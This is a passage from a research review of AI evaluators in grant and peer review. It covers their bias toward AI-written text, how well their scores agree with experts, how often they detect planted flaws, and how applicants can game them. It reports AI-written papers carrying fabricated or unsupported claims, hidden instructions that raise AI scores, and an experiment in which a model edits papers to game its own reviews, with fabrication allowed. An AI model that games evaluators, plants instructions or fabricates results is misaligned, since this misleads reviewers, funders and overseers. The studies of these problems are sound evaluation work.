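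The scores give some reason to doubt this. Reviewers identified DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's proposals as AI-written at similar rates, 81 and 84 per cent, but gave DeepSeek's the highest average score of any writer, 3.74, and ChatGPT's the lowest. Suspicion alone can't explain that difference. Some of the reviewers' complaints were also about substance, such as irrelevant methods and unrealistic timelines.

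When questions have checkable answers, researchers can test evaluators for bias without a human baseline. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a study by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. Proposals can't be checked this way, so researchers have two imperfect options. They can compare evaluators with people, or they can keep the facts the same and change only who writes them up.

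### Student proposals and conference papers

*Beyond Better Ideas* found a much smaller effect. Its 70 proposals were the first and revised drafts of one-page research plans by 35 student teams, on language technology or machine learning. Across six ratings, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 3.90 to teams that worked with AI and 3.76 to teams that did not. The human reviewers gave both groups 3.605, so GPT-4.1 favoured the teams that worked with AI by 0.13 more than the humans did. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 per cent of the time.

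Compared with human reviewers, GPT-4.1 favoured the AI-assisted proposals most on "broad applicability", meaning whether an idea could work in other fields. GPT-4.1 scored them 0.35 higher on this criterion, while human reviewers scored them 0.16 lower. A claim that a method will generalise is easy to write and hard to check from one page. On correctness, GPT-4.1 favoured the AI-assisted proposals less than the human reviewers did.

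These results have serious limits. AI-assisted and unassisted teams worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20, so GPT-4.1 may have scored some topics higher regardless of AI assistance. Two drafts by the same team are also not independent evidence. Four models scored the proposals, but the paper makes this comparison only for GPT-4.1, which agreed best with the human reviewers overall.

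Evidence from paper review covers far more documents. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large AI conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It classed a text as AI-assisted if the vocabulary suggested AI had produced more than 15 per cent of it.

At first, review scores from ICLR in 2024 and 2025 seemed to show that reviewers who used AI clearly favoured AI-assisted papers. Reviewers who showed no sign of using AI gave unassisted papers an average of 5.12 out of 10 and AI-assisted papers 4.15. Reviewers who used AI gave them 5.37 and 4.78. Their scores were therefore 0.25 points higher for unassisted papers and 0.63 points higher for AI-assisted ones, a difference of 0.38 points.

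But the two groups of papers differed in quality, and the two kinds of reviewer may also have read papers of different quality. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The excess fell to about 0.10, which chance could plausibly explain. A separate analysis of accepted papers found no reliable sign of favouritism.

They then had GPT-4o review papers by itself. Its excess was 0.63 for a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions and −0.04 for accepted papers. At the other two conferences, whose public records contain mostly accepted papers, the excess was 0.03 or less. These differences arose because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a score between 6 and 7.

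For example, an evaluator might give every paper 6.5 without reading it, while human reviewers give strong papers 6.5 and weak ones 4. The evaluator then scores weak papers 2.5 points higher than people do, and strong papers the same. If a larger share of the weak papers are AI-assisted, the evaluator will seem to favour AI, although it cannot tell which papers are AI-assisted. At ICLR, 6.2 per cent of the papers in the lowest quality band were AI-assisted, compared with 2.2 per cent in the highest.

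This is a convincing account of the conference results, but it cannot explain the physics experiment, because an evaluator that scored everything alike would have shown no gap between the two groups of proposals. Human reviewers gave both groups the same average, while the AI reviewers rated the AI-written proposals well above the others.

The conference analysis doesn't rule out a moderate preference either, because it contains few AI-assisted papers. The highest quality band had only 29 of them in the within-paper comparison, so the excess of 0.37 there may be due to chance.

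### Why the results differ

| Documents | AI's part in the writing | Evaluator | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics proposals (1–5) | Wrote everything | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.89 |
| Physics proposals (1–5) | Wrote everything | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 0.95 |
| Student proposals (1–5) | Worked with a team | GPT-4.1 | 0.13 |
| ICLR papers (1–10) | More than 15% of text | Reviewers using AI | 0.10 |
| ICLR 2025, all papers (1–10) | More than 15% of text | GPT-4o | 0.63 |
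| ICLR 2025, accepted papers (1–10) | More than 15% of text | GPT-4o | −0.04 |

The simplest explanation is that the texts differed in how much AI writing they contained, and so in how much AI style an evaluator could reward. AI wrote the physics proposals from start to finish, whereas the students and most conference authors mixed its text with their own. GPT-4.1 correctly identified which student proposals came from AI-assisted teams only 60 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on how the text was prepared, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The strongest models made no such mistakes on the physics proposals.

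Proposals may also be more vulnerable than conference papers because they depend more on prose and give an evaluator little else to weigh.

Differences in how the studies used AI may also have mattered. The AI reviewers in the physics experiment read all 32 proposals in a single pass, which could have exaggerated the contrast between polished and plain writing, whereas GPT-4.1 scored the student proposals one at a time. The evaluators also span about two years of model development, and in the conference data a person could overrule the AI before submitting a score. None of these studies changed one factor while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. If the amount of AI text is the main factor, AI evaluators will most strongly favour applicants who let a model write the whole proposal.

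### Same facts, different writers

Experiments outside grant review can control the content more tightly. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each of 109 human-written advertisements to a list of features. Five models then wrote new advertisements from the lists, and the same five chose which product to recommend. For 100 scientific papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text and were told to roughly match the length of the original. The test with 250 film summaries was less controlled, because the models received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option.

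| Choice | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The effect was weaker when GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the descriptions. Models chose its product descriptions 66 per cent of the time, and people chose them 29 per cent of the time. For papers the figures were 60 and 49 per cent. For films they were 56 and 57 per cent, so models favoured GPT-3.5's descriptions no more than people did.

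Abstracts are the closest of these to proposals, and the results for them suggest that quality and bias can both contribute to the models' preference. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals, perhaps because they were better written, but models preferred them more often. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for papers inconclusive for this reason. The human baseline is also limited because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of description.

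These texts did not state who had written them, so Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were recognising AI authorship at all. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that the models may have been responding to style. A familiar style could create a halo effect, in which liking the prose makes the product seem better. They argue that this would still be a bias, because the style of an advertisement gives no information about the product, and that people who write without AI would lose out in the same way. This argument is harder to apply to proposals, because a clear plan can be a sign of a competent team.

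Hiring is a closer parallel in one respect, because applicants write about themselves and an organisation screens them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common, had seven models produce new versions, and then tested the models as evaluators. After controlling for content quality, they estimated major models' bias towards their own versions over the human ones at between 67 and 82 per cent.

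In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

### Their own writing or any AI writing?

Xu and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but their shortlisting figures can't distinguish it from a general preference for AI writing, because they compare an AI-written CV with a human-written one. When they compared CVs written by different models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to those by Meta's Llama 3.3, with a bias of 69 per cent, and to those by GPT-4o, with a bias of 28 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own.

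Żatuchin tested the same question on the data from the experiment with products, papers and films. Because the same five models wrote and chose, the results for each kind of description form a five-by-five grid. Each cell holds the share of choices in which model *j* preferred model *i*'s text to the human text. Żatuchin split that share into parts:

share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error

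Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ measures how attractive writer *i* is to every model, and bⱼ measures how strongly model *j* favours AI text in general. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own writing, so it measures self-preference.

In the product test, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent of the time, so γ was 0.013. Across all three tests it was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin then reassigned which model counted as a text's own author in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, self-preference was at least as large as with the true authors, so the result could easily be chance. The analysis would have had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a self-preference of five points.

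The models' shared preference for AI-written text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. If AI evaluators do the same with proposals, applicants have little reason to guess which model a funder uses, because writing with any good model would help. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculations use public data that others can check.

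That doesn't rule out self-preference. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin cites other studies in which evaluators gave models from their own family an advantage of about 3 to 12 points. Results for individual models vary even more. When Yang and colleagues tested 20 evaluators, eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down.

### What might cause the preference

Early research concentrated on self-recognition. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models could recognise summaries they had written. As Xu and colleagues recount, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could do this to some extent, and the models that were better at it also favoured their own summaries more. Self-recognition could explain why a model prefers its own writing, but it doesn't easily explain why different models share a preference. Both AI reviewers in the physics experiment liked ChatGPT's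 proposals best, and if Claude recognises its own work, it can't have mistaken those proposals for its own. Two later studies of ten models, which Żatuchin also cites, found no consistent self-recognition.

A broader hypothesis is that models recognise AI writing in general and score it higher. The perfect authorship guesses in the physics experiment are consistent with this, but they don't show that recognition affected the scores. A direct test would attach false authorship labels to the same text. Żatuchin reports that Chae and colleagues did something like this and found that merely labelling a text as the evaluator's own changed its score.

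Xu and colleagues tried to make models less able to recognise their own writing when evaluating CVs. They either told the models to ignore where a CV came from or combined each evaluator's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. This reduced the evaluators' preference for their own CVs over human-written ones by 17 to 63 per cent. They see this as evidence that self-recognition causes the preference. But adding other models' votes would dilute any bias peculiar to one evaluator, whatever its cause, so the voting result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

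Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity instead, also in 2024. As Żatuchin describes their work, they found that evaluators gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N words, where pₖ is the probability the model gave to word k before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₖ)

A text's perplexity is 5 if the model gives every word a probability of one in five, and 20 if it gives every word one in twenty. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words to which the model gave a high probability. Text from other models with overlapping training material should have fairly low perplexity too.

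Familiarity would therefore explain why different models favour similar texts and why self-preference is hard to find. It would also put specialists at a disadvantage. The reviewers in the physics experiment recognised human proposals partly by unusual jargon, such as "donuts" and "blobs", and by references to particular papers and instruments. Such details are signs of expertise but are also hard for a model to predict. The experiment did not measure perplexity, so applying this explanation to proposals is still a guess.

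The scores by criterion suggest a simpler explanation, that models favour tidy structure. The AI reviewers cited parallel sentences, long lists of tools, round timelines and standard steps for reducing risk as signs of AI writing. The rubric rewards several of these features. A 5 for resources required a precise account of data, software, AI tools and computing needs, and a 5 for feasibility required clear treatment of risks. A model that applies the rubric literally may give full marks for a complete list of tools, even if a physicist would see that half of them are irrelevant. If so, the preference comes partly from the wording of the funder's criteria, and a different rubric might reduce it.

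These explanations overlap, because tidy text is often predictable text. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues rewrote competing answers in a single style, which reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Style therefore seems to account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it. Laurito and colleagues raise the possibility that human writing carries signs of class, nationality or race that trigger social biases, and that AI writing lacks them. Clumsy grammar cannot be the main cause in the physics experiment, because the organisers had already corrected it.

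### What a bonus does to a competition

Even a small bonus can change who wins, because funders support only the highest-ranked proposals. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that human-written and AI-written proposals are equally good and that half of the applicants use AI. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The evaluator adds b points to every AI-written proposal, and the funder funds the top 20 per cent.

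The funding line, t points above the human-written average, must satisfy

½[1 − Φ((t − b)/0.5)] + ½[1 − Φ(t/0.5)] = 0.20

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. With a bonus of 0.9, about the size in the physics experiment, t is 1.05. A human-written proposal then has to be 2.1 standard deviations better than its group's average to win, but an AI-written one only 0.3.

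| Bonus for AI-written text | AI-written proposals funded | Human-written proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 0.13 points | 24% | 16% |
| 0.9 points | 38% | 2% |

In a competition with 100 proposals and 20 awards, applicants who used AI would win about 19 awards with the larger bonus and about 12 with the smaller one, which matches the student proposals.

The effect of a bonus depends as much on the spread of the scores as on the bonus's size. A standard deviation of 0.5 is typical of the AI reviewers in the physics experiment, but GPT-4.1's scores for the student proposals were much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. With that spread, a bonus of 0.13 would give success rates of 27 and 13 per cent. A slight preference can therefore considerably distort the results when an evaluator gives proposals similar scores.

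The advantage also grows when funding is scarcer. If the funder could pay for only the top 10 per cent of proposals, and the spread were still 0.5, a bonus of 0.13 would give AI-written proposals a success rate of about 12 per cent and human-written ones about 8 per cent. AI-written proposals would win about 1.6 times as often, up from 1.4 times when 20 per cent are funded.

Adding human reviewers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a funder averages one AI score with scores from two human reviewers who have no preference, a bonus of 0.9 for AI-written proposals shrinks to 0.3. If the averages still have a standard deviation of 0.5, 28 per cent of AI-written proposals and 12 per cent of human-written ones would win funding.

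## How well do AI scores match expert judgement?

An AI evaluator with no preference for AI-written text could still judge proposals poorly. Before relying on its scores, a funder would want to know whether they agree with some good standard of merit, which researchers call validity, and whether the same proposal gets about the same score on a second reading, which this section calls stability.

An AI evaluator can be consistent without being accurate, or the reverse. A program that scored proposals by word count would give each proposal the same score every time, but the scores would be useless. An evaluator whose scores were right on average but varied by a point from run to run would help only a funder willing to run it many times and average the scores.

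The validity of AI scores is harder to measure than their stability, because nearly every study has to use human experts' scores as its standard. To measure stability, researchers can run the software on the same document a hundred times, with no earlier run affecting the next.

### How much experts disagree

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 in their main analysis. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder, so at least 71 per cent of the variation in individual scores had other sources.

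Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k reviews:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Research Council of Norway, which supplied most of the data, the reliability of a single review (r) was 0.23. Applications received about 3.5 reviews each, so the reliability of their average score (R) was about 0.5. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good, which would take 11 reviewers per application at the Research Council and between 8 and 14 across the four funders.

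Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent, because reviewers mostly disagree about particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than others, perhaps because specialists notice more to argue about.

The reliability of human scores limits how closely any AI evaluator can match their average. If the average has a reliability of 0.5, even the scores of a judge who knew every proposal's true merit would correlate with it at only √0.5, or about 0.7. An AI evaluator's correlation of 0.3 is therefore not as poor as it looks, though it is still far below what is possible.

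Experts also agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, set a hypothetical funding threshold and checked whether pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of it. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because the unfundable range was much wider, so two quite different scores within it still counted as agreement. Even so, human scores seem to be a better standard for testing whether AI can screen out weak proposals than whether it can choose winners.

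Some competitions are more consistent. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement between reviewers in an EU fellowship scheme, which they attribute partly to the strength of the proposals.

### Scores on real applications

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested AI evaluators on 142 applications from 1994 for medical fellowships in Sweden, where the law gives the public access to official documents. The applications are famous because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used them in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores, so an AI evaluator that agreed perfectly with the experts who scored them would have reproduced that disparity.

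Sandström and Thelwall scanned the printed applications, corrected the text and translated the Swedish ones into English. Six open-weight models scored each application five times, giving marks from 0 to 4 for the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence. A funder can download and run such models without sending confidential text to an outside company. They compared the AI and expert rankings using Spearman's correlation.

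The average correlation between AI and expert scores was 0.22. The best result was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Thelwall and his colleagues later used on UKRI applications. That is about half the correlation of 0.62 between two expert panels that had scored the same 26 applications. The comparison is rough because, with so few applications, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the panels' correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.81. Individual experts would also probably agree with each other less than panels do.

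Gemma's correlation of 0.33 came from titles and summaries alone. With the full text it was 0.24, though across the models neither version was clearly better. The models also rated the applicants' competence even though the researchers had removed personal information. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns rather than meaningful evaluations. A model may have learned which topics and methods experts in a field tend to value, which would help it guess their scores without judging whether the plan makes sense.

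The UKRI test was newer and much larger. Thelwall and colleagues used 2,267 applications from 2023 to two of its research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. Gemma 3 27B was again the best of six models, with a correlation of 0.26 between the average of its ten scores and the reviewers' average. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did worse.

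A human reviewer would probably have done somewhat better. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at r, one more reviewer's scores should correlate with the average of k others at

r√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

UKRI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.24, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between one reviewer's score and the average of three others. Gemma's scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores at 0.19, below the 0.24 between reviewers. Gemma had the advantage of ten readings, but it saw only the sections on vision and approach, while the reviewers saw the whole application.

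The difference matters in triage. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and removes the 200 with the lowest scores from one evaluator. The table compares those removals with the ranking that three other human reviewers would produce, assuming scores follow bell curves.

| Who chooses the 200 | Removed from the reviewers' weakest 200 | Removed from the reviewers' strongest 200 |
|---|---|---|
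| A lottery | 40 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B (correlation 0.26) | 62 | 22 |
| One more human reviewer (0.34) | 70 | 17 |

Gemma is clearly better than a lottery and almost as good as a person, but it would reject 22 of the applications that reviewers liked best. Some of those would have ranked high because of lucky reviews, and nobody could tell which. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, people check every proposal the filter flags, so mistakes like these do less harm.

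Agreement with UKRI's funding panels was weaker. Gemma's scores correlated at 0.14 with those of individual panel members, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.38. The members had all seen the same reviews before scoring, so some of their agreement may come from shared information. They also scored only shortlisted applications, which are harder to tell apart. Thelwall and colleagues think AI could replace one reviewer at the first stage but is too weak to replace the panel.

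More capable models may do better. UKRI kept the applications in a secure environment with no internet access, which ruled out the leading commercial systems, as it would for any funder with the same confidentiality rules. Results also depend on the type of proposal. Thelwall and colleagues cite tests by Ding and colleagues on requests to use equipment at a physics facility. Correlations in those tests ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across years and tools.

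### Planted flaws and repeated readings

A correlation with expert scores cannot show whether a model has noticed a proposal's flaws. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deliberately damaging six real computer science proposals to UKRI's engineering council. Its 42 changes included inflating the budget, shortening the timetable, removing key staff and deleting the explanation of an acronym.

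GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed proposals with planted flaws in three ways. It read the whole proposal in one pass, read it in groups of related sections, or simulated a "council" of five characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, and combined their reviews. Three other models checked whether each review had criticised the planted flaw. On a sample of 50 cases, two of the three matched a human judge's decision every time.

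The reviews caught 21 per cent of the flaws overall, counting each partial detection as half. Reading by section worked best. The council did no better than a single pass, despite costing much more to run.

| What the researchers damaged | One pass | By section |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 36% | 53% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% |
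| Team's competence | 9% | 13% |

The result for fit with the call probably overstates how well the model detects poor fit. Thorne and colleagues created those flaws by altering the funder's call and leaving the proposal unchanged. The model may have been trained on many similar calls and detected that the altered ones were unusual.

The AI missed most problems with clarity, apparently because language models are good at filling gaps. A model that can work out what an undefined acronym means doesn't flag that it might confuse a human reader. But the reviewers who had helped to design the test had complained several times about unexplained acronyms and missing background.

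*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. The model caught a similar share of the flaws in the proposals, 29 per cent, when it read them section by section. But the documents and flaws were different, and Thorne and colleagues did not ask people to review the damaged proposals, so this doesn't establish that the model was as good as a human reviewer.

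The experiment also measured how consistent scores were across repeated readings of the same document. With one pass, the intraclass correlation was 0.14, so about 86 per cent of the variation in scores was noise between readings. The scores from repeated readings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the six-point scale, so two readings would typically differ by about a point. Reading by section raised the intraclass correlation to 0.50, but with the council it was only 0.11.

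By the Spearman–Brown formula, a funder would have to average 19 single-pass readings to reach a reliability of 0.75, but only three readings by section. Reading by section also produced scores about 1.2 points lower than the other methods, so a funder that switched methods halfway through a competition could move a proposal by more than a grade.

The study used one small model and six proposals from one university, so its exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Its comparison between methods is more useful, because it shows that how a funder divides up the reading can matter as much as the number of readings.

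### When nearly everything scores well

The largest collection of AI reviews covers conference papers. In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) had models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family review papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. They asked for a positive, a negative and a neutral review of each paper, and obtained 81,850 reviews.

Of the about 27,000 reviews produced with the neutral request, only 35 gave a score below the acceptance threshold. The most common score was 8 out of 10, a clear accept on the scale used. The model's recommendations therefore matched the conference's decisions on accepted papers, but it also recommended accepting nearly all the rejected ones.

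When asked for a "negative" review, the model gave scores below the threshold, usually 4, and when asked for a "positive" one, it gave mostly 8s and 9s. The person who writes the instructions can therefore decide the verdict in advance.

Inflated scores let almost every proposal past a fixed pass mark, which helps weak proposals most. They also make a ranking less useful when they bunch together, as they did here. If hundreds of proposals all get 8, the funder needs another way to separate them. Averaging repeated runs can break the ties, but small random differences may then decide the order.

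Mixing human and AI reviews can also damage the ranking. Suppose four people each give a proposal 5 out of 10, and it fails because the pass mark is 6. If two of them had submitted inflated AI reviews with a score of 8, the average would have been 6.5, and the proposal would have passed and ranked above one that received four 6s from human reviewers. A few reviewers privately using chatbots can therefore damage a ranking more than one lenient model that scores every proposal.

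### Conferences with AI on both sides

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper and used AI reviewers for the first selection. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by its organisers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports that 253 of the 315 submissions were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each complete submission from 1 to 6 with the same instructions. The organisers had adjusted these instructions using past ICLR papers to bring the AI scores closer to human ones.

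GPT-5 gave papers an average score of 2.30, Claude gave 3.0 and Gemini gave 4.23. The organisers required an average of 4.0 across the three models, which 79 papers reached. The average paper would have passed on Gemini's score alone but fallen far short on GPT-5's.

Human experts then read the 79 papers without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only favourable results.

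These comparisons cover only the 79 papers that advanced because of high AI scores. Some of those scores were probably high by luck, so the AI reviewers would look generous on this group even if they were fair overall. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the data can't show how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

The organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both sets of reviews. Among the human reviewers, an economics professor found a paper on simulated job markets really interesting and its results well supported, while others thought papers were technically correct but uncreative. A separate program searched the web for every cited reference and, in more than half of the 253 submissions, found at least one it could not confirm.

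Some AI systems review the papers they write. The first version of The AI Scientist, a program from the company Sakana AI, develops research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews its own drafts. Such a reviewer might catch mistakes early, but its approval is weak evidence of a paper's quality because it is part of the system that wrote the paper.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the AI Scientist and four similar systems. Each system received the research questions from eight award-winning papers, and together they produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to submit. The other 37 went to the International Conference on AI Scientists, where three AI reviewers assessed them and accepted ten, none from the AI Scientist. Gaddipati and colleagues attribute the second version's failure mainly to poor writing.

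Three human reviewers then read each accepted paper. Their average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject, and 59 per cent of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Half of the accepted papers came from Agent Laboratory, a system that also reviews its own drafts. The rate for those papers was also 59 per cent, although they had passed the system's internal AI reviewer and three external ones.

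The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and the AI reviewers may have been biased towards AI-written text. The systems that wrote the papers used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now well out of date.

The AI reviewers' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for the importance of the contribution, but at only 0.29 for the overall rating. These figures are uncertain because they come from just ten papers, but they suggest that an AI reviewer can rank papers sensibly on some criteria and still accept papers that people would reject.

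### What an AI evaluator can check

AI evaluators are most dependable on checks with a clear answer in the documents, such as whether a required section is missing or an applicant holds the right qualification. None of the grant experiments above measured errors in eligibility checks, so the best evidence for this comes from systems in use, such as Portugal's for household energy claims. A person can also verify these results quickly, and an applicant wrongly excluded for a missing form can show that it was submitted.

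Models can also find contradictions within a document. At Agents4Science, one AI reviewer found that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. In another paper, all three reviewers found mismatches between the abstract and the content. These examples don't show how often models catch such errors. In the test with damaged proposals, the best method missed about six in ten budget flaws, though some of those required judgement about priorities as well as arithmetic.

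Even the valid comments in AI reviews tend to concern compliance. Thorne and colleagues found that AI reviews included specific points about data protection and environmental sustainability where experts had usually just called the ethics section adequate. Such comments may help applicants revise, but they are of little use to a panel choosing between two good projects.

There is much less evidence on feasibility. The best method caught 27 per cent of the flaws in timelines, and a timeline that is consistent on paper can still be impossible in the laboratory. Judging novelty requires knowing what other researchers have done or are doing, which the proposal may leave out or misdescribe. Thelwall and colleagues also expect human experts to be more open than models to proposals about emerging problems, such as a new virus, because models' judgements of importance are based on older text.

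The evidence is weakest on whether the team can deliver. Reading by section caught only 13 per cent of the flaws in the team's competence. The UKRI test left out the section on the team, and the Swedish test removed the applicants' personal details, so their correlations provide almost no evidence on this criterion. Human reviewers can use what they know of an applicant or laboratory, which helps them predict who will finish the work but also allows the kind of favouritism that Wennerås and Wold found in the Swedish scores.

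## Can applicants game an AI evaluator?

In experiments, applicants can game an AI evaluator. Rewriting a document without changing its substance raises its AI score by between almost nothing and more than one point out of ten, and hidden instructions can also raise the score. Researchers know much less about whether these gains persist when a different model or a person assesses the document. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on research papers, because funders seldom make proposals public.

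### Where improvement ends and gaming begins

Suppose an AI evaluator criticises a proposed clinical trial for having too few patients. The applicant could improve the project by recruiting a second hospital. If the applicant had already recruited one but mentioned it only in the budget, moving it into the research plan would improve the presentation. Leaving the trial as it is and rewording the proposal until the criticism disappears would be gaming the evaluator.

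*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, draws the line in much the same place but acknowledges that ordinary edits can fall on either side. For example, adding a comparison with earlier work may explain what is original about a project or just make the same idea look bigger.

The line between improving a text and gaming the evaluator is harder to draw for proposals than for papers, because a proposal consists largely of promises, whereas rewriting a paper can't change its results. An applicant can add a second hospital to a planned trial in one sentence, and the evaluator can't tell whether anyone has contacted the hospital. But a small trial may be the right choice, for example when the disease is rare, and explaining why gives the evaluator real information.

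AI feedback can also lead to better work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI models produced 147 data-science projects and revised them after comments from AI graders. The average score rose from 59 to 76 per cent. The number of projects that ran from start to finish, which a computer can check without a grader's opinion, rose from 107 to 116. But the feedback accounts for only part of the improvement, because four of the seven models came within three points of their final scores without feedback when they had more time and tool use at the start.

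### Ten rounds of automated editing

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested how good AI reviews are and how easily authors can exploit them. It used 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for leading language technology conferences. Its reviewers give each paper an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. About a third of the papers in the study had been rejected, whereas most earlier studies lacked rejected papers.

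Six models reviewed the papers, each with five different sets of instructions. Scores from Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, correlated with human scores at 0.28 on average, compared with 0.26 between human reviewers. This comparison favors the model, because Hatzel and colleagues matched each AI score with the closest human score. The best combination of model and instructions missed the average human score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5. The figure for human reviewers was 0.25, though few rejected papers had a second review to compare. By an AI judge's count, GPT-5.4 raised about half of the weaknesses that people had found.

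The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from the human average by 0.58 points with its best instructions and by 0.88 across all five sets, and no set worked best for every model. Even with the same instructions, when each of the four open-weight models scored a paper three times, the scores were not all the same in 40.5 per cent of cases, and the highest and lowest were more than half a point apart in 22.1 per cent.

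In the gaming test, Qwen3.6-35B was both reviewer and editor. It reviewed a paper, proposed edits in response to its review, and checked that each edit was of a permitted type and matched the text it replaced. It repeated this process on each new version for ten rounds. One set of editing instructions allowed only cosmetic changes, another neither forbade nor encouraged deeper ones, and a third allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including made-up results. As a baseline, the model also scored the unedited papers ten times.

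| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scored again) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Deeper changes neither forbidden nor encouraged | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36 per cent of papers, but 27 per cent rose without editing. Editing therefore raised the scores of roughly one paper in eleven beyond those that rose by chance, and it made a fall in score less likely. Rejected papers benefited more, with 42 per cent rising after editing and 26 per cent without it. The average effect was still small by the usual statistical standards.

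Allowing the editor to fabricate helped no more than cosmetic editing. The editor mostly added detail about methods and seldom invented results, perhaps because of its safety training. Hatzel and colleagues also suggest that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper and that the reviewer detected the contradictions.

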